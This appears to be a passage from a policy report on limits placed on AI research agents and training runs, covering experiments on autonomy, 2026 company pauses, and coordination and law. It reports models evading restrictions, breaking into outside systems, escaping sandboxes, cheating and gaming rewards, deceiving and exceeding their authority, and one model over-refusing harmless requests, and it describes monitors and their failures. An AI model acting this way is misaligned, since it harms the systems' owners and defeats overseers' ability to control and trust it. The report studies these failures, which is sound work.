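| Imitating example answers from any permitted source | 4.5% | 5.9 |

Each row is a single run. When the researchers repeated runs in a related experiment, the results varied by more than the differences they were trying to measure, which were mostly six to nine points. The ratio of 1.4 could therefore be due to chance, though a 20-point drop is harder to dismiss. These rules limited the agents' tools but did not limit their independence. Even so, the results suggest that a limit on scope can greatly reduce performance if it happens to exclude the technique that works, and have little effect otherwise.

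The second side result concerns run length. Chen and colleagues gave teams of twelve agents a week to improve larger models on ten safety measures at once, and reported the best score at several points during the week. A cap on run time would have stopped the agents at one of those points.

| Stop after | 32-billion-parameter model | Output ratio | 72-billion-parameter model | Output ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
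| 2 hours | 11.2 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 9.2 |
| 1 day | 17.1 | 1.3 | 20.2 | 1.9 |
| 3 days | 18.3 | 1.2 | 38.7 | 1.0 |
| 7 days | 21.6 | 1 | 38.7 | 1 |

On the 72-billion-parameter model, the agents submitted another 112 attempts over the last 80 hours without improving on their best. A three-day cap would not have changed the final score there, but would have lowered it by about a sixth on the smaller model. A two-hour cap would have lowered both scores substantially. There was only one run per model, and agents with a day to work might have planned differently from agents with a week. Still, for this kind of work, most of the gain from long runs seems to come in the first few days.

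The highest scores may also matter less than they appear to. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the rankings. On deception, the untrained model had a harm score of 7.5 out of 10. A middle-ranked method reduced this to 5.4 and the winner reduced it to 5.7, a difference that could be due to chance. On prompt injection, a middle-ranked method achieved 6.2 of the winner's 6.6 points of improvement. Chen and colleagues leave the question open because they audited only four methods for each failure. If the pattern holds, a restricted agent that finds a decent method loses little safety by missing the top-scoring one.

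In the week-long run on the smaller model, the highest-scoring attempt reached 48.0, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model had started refusing harmless requests. The winning attempt scored 21.6. A rival team without a rule against such refusals could have announced a score more than twice as high for a less useful model.

A monitor that read the records afterwards confirmed that the agents still cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. But Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a later model might.

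### Errors that nobody notices

Both experiments gave agents a number to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of alignment research has no such number. Its four authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They use a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from Jan Leike, who also co-wrote the April study. A task is crisp if experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, as with a mathematical proof. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a large one, have no clear criteria.

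Using AI agents for alignment research is a concern on tasks where people's judgement is also systematically wrong. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether its next model is scheming. It can't safely release the model and see what happens, so it has to judge how far to trust indirect evidence, such as honesty tests. An agent that learns from people's ratings of such judgements will learn their mistakes too, even if it has no wish to deceive, and human reviewers will tend to overlook those same mistakes.

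Even correct results can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a laboratory initially puts the probability of scheming at 50%, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are therefore worthless, the probability is about 5%, some 50 times higher. Agents built on one model may share many such assumptions, including some that nobody has noticed.

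Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse with agents. Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might, for instance, put "scheming" in a test's file name and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. Physics has recovered from long-lived errors because later experiments exposed them, but an error in alignment research might not be exposed until a dangerous model is released.

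Bowkis and colleagues argue this without estimating how often such errors occur, and many of today's errors are still easy to catch. Chen and colleagues accept the distinction and chose failures with existing tests partly because of it. Anthropic hopes that good weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge fuzzier work. But according to Bowkis and colleagues, nobody could directly check whether that training had worked unless they could already judge the fuzzy work.

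The argument by Bowkis and colleagues counts against handing over an entire alignment project to agents, since a wrong answer might go unnoticed. But it also weakens the case for human approval, because a reviewer with flawed judgement will approve the flawed step. It better supports limiting how much research agents produce, or condensing that research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could periodically turn a large body of results into a few new experiments that capture most of what it had learned, which people could then examine properly.

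### Human direction when the goal is unclear

The closest thing so far to a direct comparison is a Meta study of a different task. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to create tests for other research agents. A good test had to be both valid and difficult for current models. The agent worked through ten rounds of revision with varying amounts of human direction.

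When the agent made a test without human direction, Claude Opus 5, which had no part in creating the test, scored 98 out of 100. When a person told the agent in one sentence to make a test about replies to peer reviewers, Opus 5 scored 83.1. When the agent instead received a detailed brief and a set of chosen sources, Opus 5 scored 65.9. On tests about spotting research ideas that had already failed, Opus 5 scored 90.7 when the agent worked from a one-sentence instruction and 84.4 when it worked from a detailed brief.

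Several things changed at once in these comparisons, because the undirected agent also chose its own topic and the detailed brief came with better sources. To separate out the effect of guidance, Li and colleagues let one project run for five rounds, copied it, and gave human guidance to only one of the copies. The guided copy ended up with a harder test than the unguided one.

Human direction helped here but made no difference in the August study, perhaps because the August agents already had a score to improve, while Meta's agent had to decide what was worth measuring. If so, direction is most useful for the fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. But Meta's agent received advice and never had to wait for permission, so the experiment doesn't show how much an approval requirement would have hindered it. Li and colleagues expect the benefit of human direction to change as models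 improve.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment has given the same agent the same open-ended alignment questions under different autonomy limits and had experts judge the results. Such an experiment would need to separate the effect of stopping an agent from the effect of a person reviewing its work. One way is to include agents that stop every day and resume without anyone having read their work. The experiment sketched here would have five conditions, all with the same model, the same tools and six days per question.

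| Condition | Longest unattended run | What a person does before the end |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Six days | Nothing |
| Plan approval | Six days | Approves or rejects the plan once |
| Daily stop | One day | Nothing; the agent resumes from its notes |
| Daily checkpoint | One day | Reads the work and may redirect the agent |
| Per-action approval | Minutes | Approves every command |

Comparing the unrestricted agents with the ones that have a daily stop would show how much limiting run length hurts results. Comparing the daily stop with the daily checkpoint would show what the person adds. As in Meta's experiment, researchers could also copy a project halfway through and continue it under two conditions, which would remove much of the effect of luck from the comparison.

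The budget has to include people's time. If each agent got the $3,000 of model use that Kirgis and colleagues allowed, ten hours of checkpoints at $150 an hour would add $1,500 to the supervised agent's budget. The unrestricted agent should get the same amount in extra model use, or the experiment would favour supervision.

Kirgis and colleagues took their questions from unpublished papers and had the original authors grade the results. The experiment could do the same with alignment papers. Agents would write all the papers being graded, so the organisers would only need to hide which condition each paper came from, for example by having them all edited into the same format. Anyone who had supervised an agent couldn't grade its work. Each paper would need several graders, because when the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the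 decisions.

Expert graders can all miss the same error, even when they are blinded. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that people solved too recently for the model to have learned the answers, and some of the questions could be of this kind. The organisers could also plant errors in the data or code and record whether the agent, the supervisor or the graders found each one. The main result would be the number of sound findings in each condition. The organisers would count undetected errors separately, because an unrestricted agent could produce more sound findings but also leave more errors undetected.

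The biggest obstacle is the number of projects needed. If grades on a six-point scale typically vary by about 1.2 points and the true difference between two conditions is one point, an experiment would need around 23 projects per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and many more if the difference were smaller. Testing five conditions would take 115 projects and cost about $345,000 in model use, not counting computing hardware, supervisors and graders.

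A cheaper version could use the code Anthropic released for the August study. Researchers could rerun the study on the same alignment failures with a person in place of the monitor, or with a person reviewing progress every twelve hours, and compare the scores with those from the existing runs. This would measure the output ratio only for problems that a program can score, but each run would take two days at most.

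## Limits AI companies set on themselves, and what became of them

Nobody has run that experiment, but AI companies have repeatedly restricted their own agents and training runs, and later lifted many of the restrictions. These decisions are the closest thing to a record of what happens to limits under competition. They are only individual cases, so they can't show what a company would have done without rivals, and most of the details come from the companies themselves.

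### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now relies more on published safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of its models.

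Anthropic's later statements help explain its reasoning. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes slowing down one company from slowing the whole field, which requires coordination between governments and industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as adding that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

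The newsletter Transformer's headline about the new policy, "The end of voluntary pauses", proved premature, since Anthropic paused some of its work several times later in the year. But Anthropic chose when to pause and for how long, whereas the pledge was supposed to bind it in advance. A promise that applies only to a company with a clear lead also lapses when the race is closest, as Armstrong and colleagues' race model would predict. The change looks like erosion, because outsiders can learn of a danger from a risk report, but the report can't stop a training run.

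OpenAI made a smaller concession to competition a year earlier. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and also during development if the capability is "Critical". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. It also promised to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

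In the repeated version of the two-firm example, each firm keeps its limit because dropping it would lead the other to do the same. OpenAI's clause could work as this kind of threat, but only against a rival that expects to lose something if OpenAI loosens its safeguards, and a rival that is already behind may expect to lose little.

The 2025 framework also did little to restrict autonomy directly. It listed "Long-range Autonomy" as a subject for research and did not apply the safeguard requirements to it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), so the clause on rivals may change.

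### What the companies restricted in 2026

Several of the limits companies set in 2026 concern reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. A training environment supplies the tasks, tools and scoring. RL comes after pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of data.

| Company and date | Limit | What prompted it | How long it lasted | What replaced it | Reason stated |
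|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | General concern about powerful AI | Until February 2026 | Safety roadmaps and risk reports | A pause makes less sense without a significant lead |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | No changes to RL environments | Faulty environments were outpacing the checks | About a month | Common specification and new review process | Time to overhaul the system |
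| OpenAI, by July 2026 | No internal access to a long-running model | The model evaded restrictions | Not stated | Monitoring of whole runs, for limited access | Existing tests had missed the behaviour |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | No outside cyber tests of unreleased models; riskier RL environments off | Models entered real systems during tests | Several weeks for most RL | Real-time classifier and stronger sandboxes | Tests had relied on one layer of defence |
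| OpenAI, summer 2026 | No RL on the latest models meant for release; largest planned run on hold | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Safeguards must stay ahead of risks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | No training, testing or tool use for its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days, by OpenAI's count | Repairs and tighter network restrictions | Its safety case had assumed no internet access |
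| OpenAI, September 2026 | No release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | No end date | Other models | It did not reliably stay within its authority |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No pretraining of the next model | No specific incident | At least six weeks | Still to come | A higher standard of safety |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No general release of new frontier models | No specific incident | No end date | Still to come | Safeguards must keep pace |
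| Anthropic, November 2026 | New models may not immediately help develop later ones | Worry about AI that improves itself | 14 days per model | Nothing | To prevent uncontrolled acceleration |

### Incidents and other triggers

Four of the nine restrictions imposed in 2026 followed a specific incident. During limited internal use, OpenAI's long-running model, which had already disproved a mathematical conjecture, worked around restrictions meant to confine it. OpenAI disclosed this on 20 July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), after it had restored some access.

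Also in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and it found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic then paused some of its tests and training. Companies can evidently copy each other's caution, and if both slow down in the same month, neither loses as much ground to the other.

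On 20 September a model that OpenAI was training reached an outside internet service, although OpenAI had meant it to have no live internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused the rest of its most advanced training.

Anthropic's April freeze happened because the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and had found that some runs had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning, which might teach the model to hide what it is really doing. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using because of problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It put them back into use only after fixing them.

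OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

Amodei said that no specific incident prompted Anthropic's November delay, though Ortutay notes that the summer's incidents had increased the pressure on companies to slow down. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after it listed its shares and raised $81 billion. This could mean that the company accepted the drawbacks of a delay just when investors had begun to watch its share price, or that the new money made a delay easier to afford. The pattern of limits following incidents therefore fits the summer better than the year as a whole.

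### How long the pauses lasted

Most of the pauses that have ended were short. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks, or about 4% of a year, and Anthropic's freeze lasted about 8% of a year. Anthropic's pretraining delay would last about 12% of a year if it ended after six weeks. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that pretraining will start in January at the earliest.

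The September pause may have been shorter than it sounds. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed RL training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That count starts on the day of the incident, when OpenAI had stopped at most the affected run. It announced the wider pause on 25 September, so the wider pause lasted somewhere between six and 11 days. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which does not fit OpenAI's count.)

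Other work was paused for longer. On 18 August, after its two-week pause had ended, OpenAI was still holding back a significant number of jobs involving Astra and cybersecurity until it could move them to more secure systems. It also kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). At the end of August, some of Anthropic's high-risk training environments were still awaiting human review. OpenAI permanently abandoned the run behind the September incident. Averaging only the completed pauses would leave out these cases and make the limits look shorter than they were.

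A short pause can be enough if the company fixes the problem. In Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026), Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, asked whether OpenAI would apply a quick fix and resume as fast as possible or find the root cause. Besides closing the original gap, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments, and they found previously unknown weaknesses that let them escape. OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training.

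Those repairs concern containment, but von Arx's question also applies to the model's behaviour. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its reward signal had already correctly penalised this kind of behaviour. The model attempted it anyway. OpenAI planned to start a new run with additional alignment measures, but 11 days was probably too short to learn whether they would work.

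METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

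### Whether the new safeguards worked

In every case where work resumed after a pause, the companies said their safeguards were stronger than before. This comparison is more useful than comparing a restarted agent with one left switched off, since the restarted agent is always riskier.

OpenAI's experience with the long-running model also showed that approving actions one at a time can fail even with an attentive reviewer, because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that follows the entire run and can pause it and alert the user. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, because the model had remembered them less well as runs went on.

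To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught much more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It did not publish the catch rate. By 20 July, OpenAI had seen no serious evasion since restoring access several weeks earlier.

The safeguards did not cover every risky activity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that monitoring had focused on internal use of its best models and on their RL training, and had left out some other work with tools. Anthropic found that it had left a similar gap when it strengthened its security in the spring. It had paid too little attention to evaluations, particularly those run by other organisations, and its July incidents happened there. An alignment team could make the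 same mistake by restricting its everyday research agents but overlooking the agents in its test environments.

The September incident tested the monitoring that OpenAI had expanded in August. Under the August rules, staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报, says that the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes of the incident and reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI improved its shutdown system before resuming training.

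At Anthropic, a new classifier watches for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a critical commentary on the company's measures, argues that the alert is important. It calls only blocking an attempt a losing strategy, because even a failed attempt is a sign of misalignment that somebody should investigate.

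Anthropic's monitors flagged some faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms and the environments stayed in use. Their dismissals resemble the approval fatigue of Claude Code's users, although the reviewers were checking environments as part of their job. Anthropic has since tightened the rules for dismissing a warning.

To test the harm that faulty environments can do, the company also trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards to score well. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. The result supports the decision to freeze and repair the environments, but it exaggerates the likely effect of a few faulty ones, because the company used only environments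 known to be open to cheating.

### What the limits cost

OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much inference computing (the computing needed to run a model) as the work it monitors, though the figure varies a great deal between jobs. If total computing stays fixed, monitoring takes about 17% of it. Over a year, that is equivalent to losing about 61 days of the monitored work, more than four times the length of the two-week pause. The safeguard that follows a pause can therefore displace more work than the pause itself, although it attracts less attention.

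This limit still reduces output less than many others do. If computing power is the only bottleneck, dropping the monitoring would give an output ratio of 1.2. In the two-firm example, with a market worth 100, a firm would gain by dropping it only if it expected the resulting incidents to cost less than about 4.5, compared with 16.7 at an output ratio of 2. Competition should therefore weaken monitoring more slowly than it would weaken a rule that halves output.

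Other losses are harder to measure. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". From April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and moved some researchers out of pretraining and RL. Its product teams stopped developing most new features until they met strict criteria, which most teams had done by early summer. Anthropic did not estimate how much revenue or research it lost.

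Companies also face pressure to make safeguards less disruptive once they are in place. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its long-run monitor conservative and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less often, which it says did not weaken protection. Outsiders cannot verify this from the company's published account, which does not report how many false alarms or missed problems there were before and after the change.

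The companies also have commercial reasons to pay these costs. OpenAI argues in its policy newsletter, *Pacing our model development*, that models people can trust are essential to better products and wider use, and that the point is "not to stop progress". If customers favor models they trust, some safety spending will survive competition, but few buyers can judge how safe an AI system is, as Askell and colleagues pointed out.

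### What customers received in the meantime

Most of the 2026 limits applied to training and testing inside the companies, or to tests by their partners. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products continued during OpenAI's August pause. The September pause did not affect ChatGPT or the service other companies use to access OpenAI's models. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that month and added two smaller models to the range.

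In mid-April, during its security drive, Anthropic launched routines, which start without a person. In August, while some of its training environments were still switched off, it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Both companies placed new limits on agents in their own laboratories while giving customers' agents more freedom.

Competition is one explanation, since a stricter product can lose customers immediately, while a training pause affects sales only later. But the risks also differed. Anthropic's incidents involved models that it or its partners had deliberately run without the usual safeguards against hacking, to measure what the models could do. Released models have those safeguards, so a company concerned only with safety might also have started with its tests. A training pause has a commercial cost too, because it delays the resulting products.

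OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company letting safety limits hold back a product. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex, where it would have handled more complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference.

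Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. In this case OpenAI withheld a more autonomous model from customers because the model exceeded its authority, but the sacrifice was limited. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and a spokesperson said other models would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

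In November, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of all new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei described the resulting setbacks as "costly delays". Customers kept the models and autonomy settings they already had.

### A waiting period for research agents

Anthropic's 14-day wait comes closest to the limits that an alignment team might set for its assistants. For two weeks after Anthropic finishes training a frontier model, nobody at the company may use it to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to keep each new model from immediately speeding up work on the next.

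Amodei himself recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to competitive pressure and investors' demands for new models. That is plausible, but it is the news agency's interpretation. Anthropic could also have started with a short wait to see how well it works, since Amodei says the company may lengthen it over time.

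If a company finished a new model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would keep the latest model out of capability research about 16% of the time, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep it out between two-thirds and all of the time. The company could keep using the previous model during the wait, so it would lose only the new model's advantage over the old one.

A rule like this could make it easier for an alignment team to keep its own limits. If the wait applies only to capability research, the team could use the new model first, under whatever restrictions it chose, and its colleagues would pull ahead less quickly. Anthropic has not said whether it intends this. OpenAI gave safety research a similar priority in August, after the new security rules had interrupted alignment work along with everything else, by moving safety and alignment jobs to the approved systems first.

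Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that the company felt an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". That concern can justify both stronger defences and a quick return to work, and his remark is consistent with either. The timing doesn't show why OpenAI resumed work, because a company would have restarted within weeks whether it was worried about rivals or had finished its repairs.

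### Limits that leave no record

Nearly all of these cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have published unusually long accounts of their own failures. As with product announcements, limits that a company quietly kept or dropped are mostly missing, so the published cases can't show what share of limits survive.

Companies also tend to disclose these decisions late. OpenAI described its pause of the long-running model only after restoring access, and Anthropic disclosed its April freeze in a post at the end of August. In that post, Anthropic also said that in February it had discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards. Companies may have made many other decisions of this size without disclosing them.

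The record of incidents is also incomplete. In September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Without that inquiry, the public might have learned about the break-ins, and any limits Google imposed in response, later or not at all.

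Some limits last without attracting attention. For example, OpenAI bars its employees from giving Codex full access to their machines. The rule became public in a technical description of how the company uses Codex.

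## Agreements and rules that could keep limits in place

A company can drop a rule like that whenever it chooses. The firms in the two-firm example drop their limits because the limits reduce their output, the firms pay for too few of the incidents, and neither can count on the other to keep its limits. Agreements are meant to change what rivals do, laws mostly raise the cost of incidents for firms, and better-designed limits reduce the lost output.

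### A letter, an essay and an accord

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about AI systems that speed up AI development. It had 1,134 signatories at launch (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

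thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reprints the text. The signatories wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development across the whole field. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they wanted the ability to brake and did not ask anyone to use it yet.

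More than a thousand insiders calling competition the obstacle is good evidence of how the pressure feels from inside. But they were writing about the speed of AI development as a whole, which is a different matter from a company loosening its approval prompts because a rival did. Signing also committed nobody to anything. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company but expected the need to slow down "at some point in the future", according to thezvi. A letter doesn't change the companies' payoffs either. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same structure as the two-firm example.

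About six weeks later, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei considers the evaluators key to verifying any promise about pace and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

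Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay. But he thought research was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's suggestion would leave companies free to loosen every limit on their internal research agents.

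An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes how a joint limit could work. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause and notify the others, who would pause related work as well, so rivals could not use the pause to get ahead. The proposal cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought companies should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

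On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee this work. The accord is not legally enforceable. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

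Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the White House AI accord as "police yourselves". The accord names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Outside evaluators assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the text reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A company that intends its agents to run unattended for a week could therefore pass the assessment.

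### What had happened by December

Companies have begun to carry out the part involving outside evaluators. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is also working with other evaluators, who have less access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

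thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises both Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but argues that neither has delivered the full access it promised. Companies have intellectual property to protect, and sharing everything turned out to be expensive and annoying.

By early December the companies had announced no joint limit on the pace of AI development. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing frontier models after September and explained that they meant to moderate the pace, not stop the work. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

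Anthropic restricted itself with a training delay and a 14-day wait before a new model may help develop later ones. According to Freedom Bunker, the wait does not apply to safety work, so Anthropic's alignment teams can use a new model before their colleagues use it for capability research.

Coordination between governments has made the least progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomes a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. But according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected the proposed slowdown, and China responded by calling it a "Cold War playbook".

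### What competition law allows

Amodei warned in September that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging". The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a pact to slow AI development could look like one. A statute that protects joint research would only partly protect such a pact.

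A lawsuit filed nine days after the essay accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Companies that agreed to limit their AI agents' autonomy would have to convince a regulator that their agreement was different because it aimed to make products safer, while the diesel agreement made them worse for the public.

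AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the companies from new competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

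The Justice Department's antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, suggested that existing law allows some safety cooperation. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical warnings about cyber threats. However, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains, that statement does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate on pace, capabilities or release dates.

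Two companies could probably tell each other how an agent escaped a sandbox, and each could publish its own autonomy limits. Promising each other that no research agent will run for more than 24 hours is legally riskier, because it restricts how much both can produce. The promise might be easier to defend if it covered only alignment research assistants, since companies mostly don't sell alignment research. A government would remove most of the legal doubt by imposing the same limit on everyone.

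### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and override or stop it. The Act also requires overseers to stay aware of people's tendency to trust a machine's output too much. It does not generally require a person to approve each action, so an agent that works for hours could comply if a competent person could follow its work and step in.

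Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so carelessness can be expensive even when nothing goes wrong. But the European Union postponed the duty in 2026. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the obligations for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

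Even then, the duty will probably not apply to most coding and research agents. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The agent that upgrades the web shop's payment library would not be high-risk unless the shop also used it to rank job applicants. The Act also exempts systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research, which would cover a purpose-built alignment research assistant.

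The companies that make the underlying models have separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks. These duties could lead a company to limit its agents, but it can largely choose its own safeguards. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work mostly without people.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A company that finishes a new model every 90 days would finish about four between audits. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws evidently don't think such laws are enough. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that probably only coordination between the companies can prevent a catastrophe.

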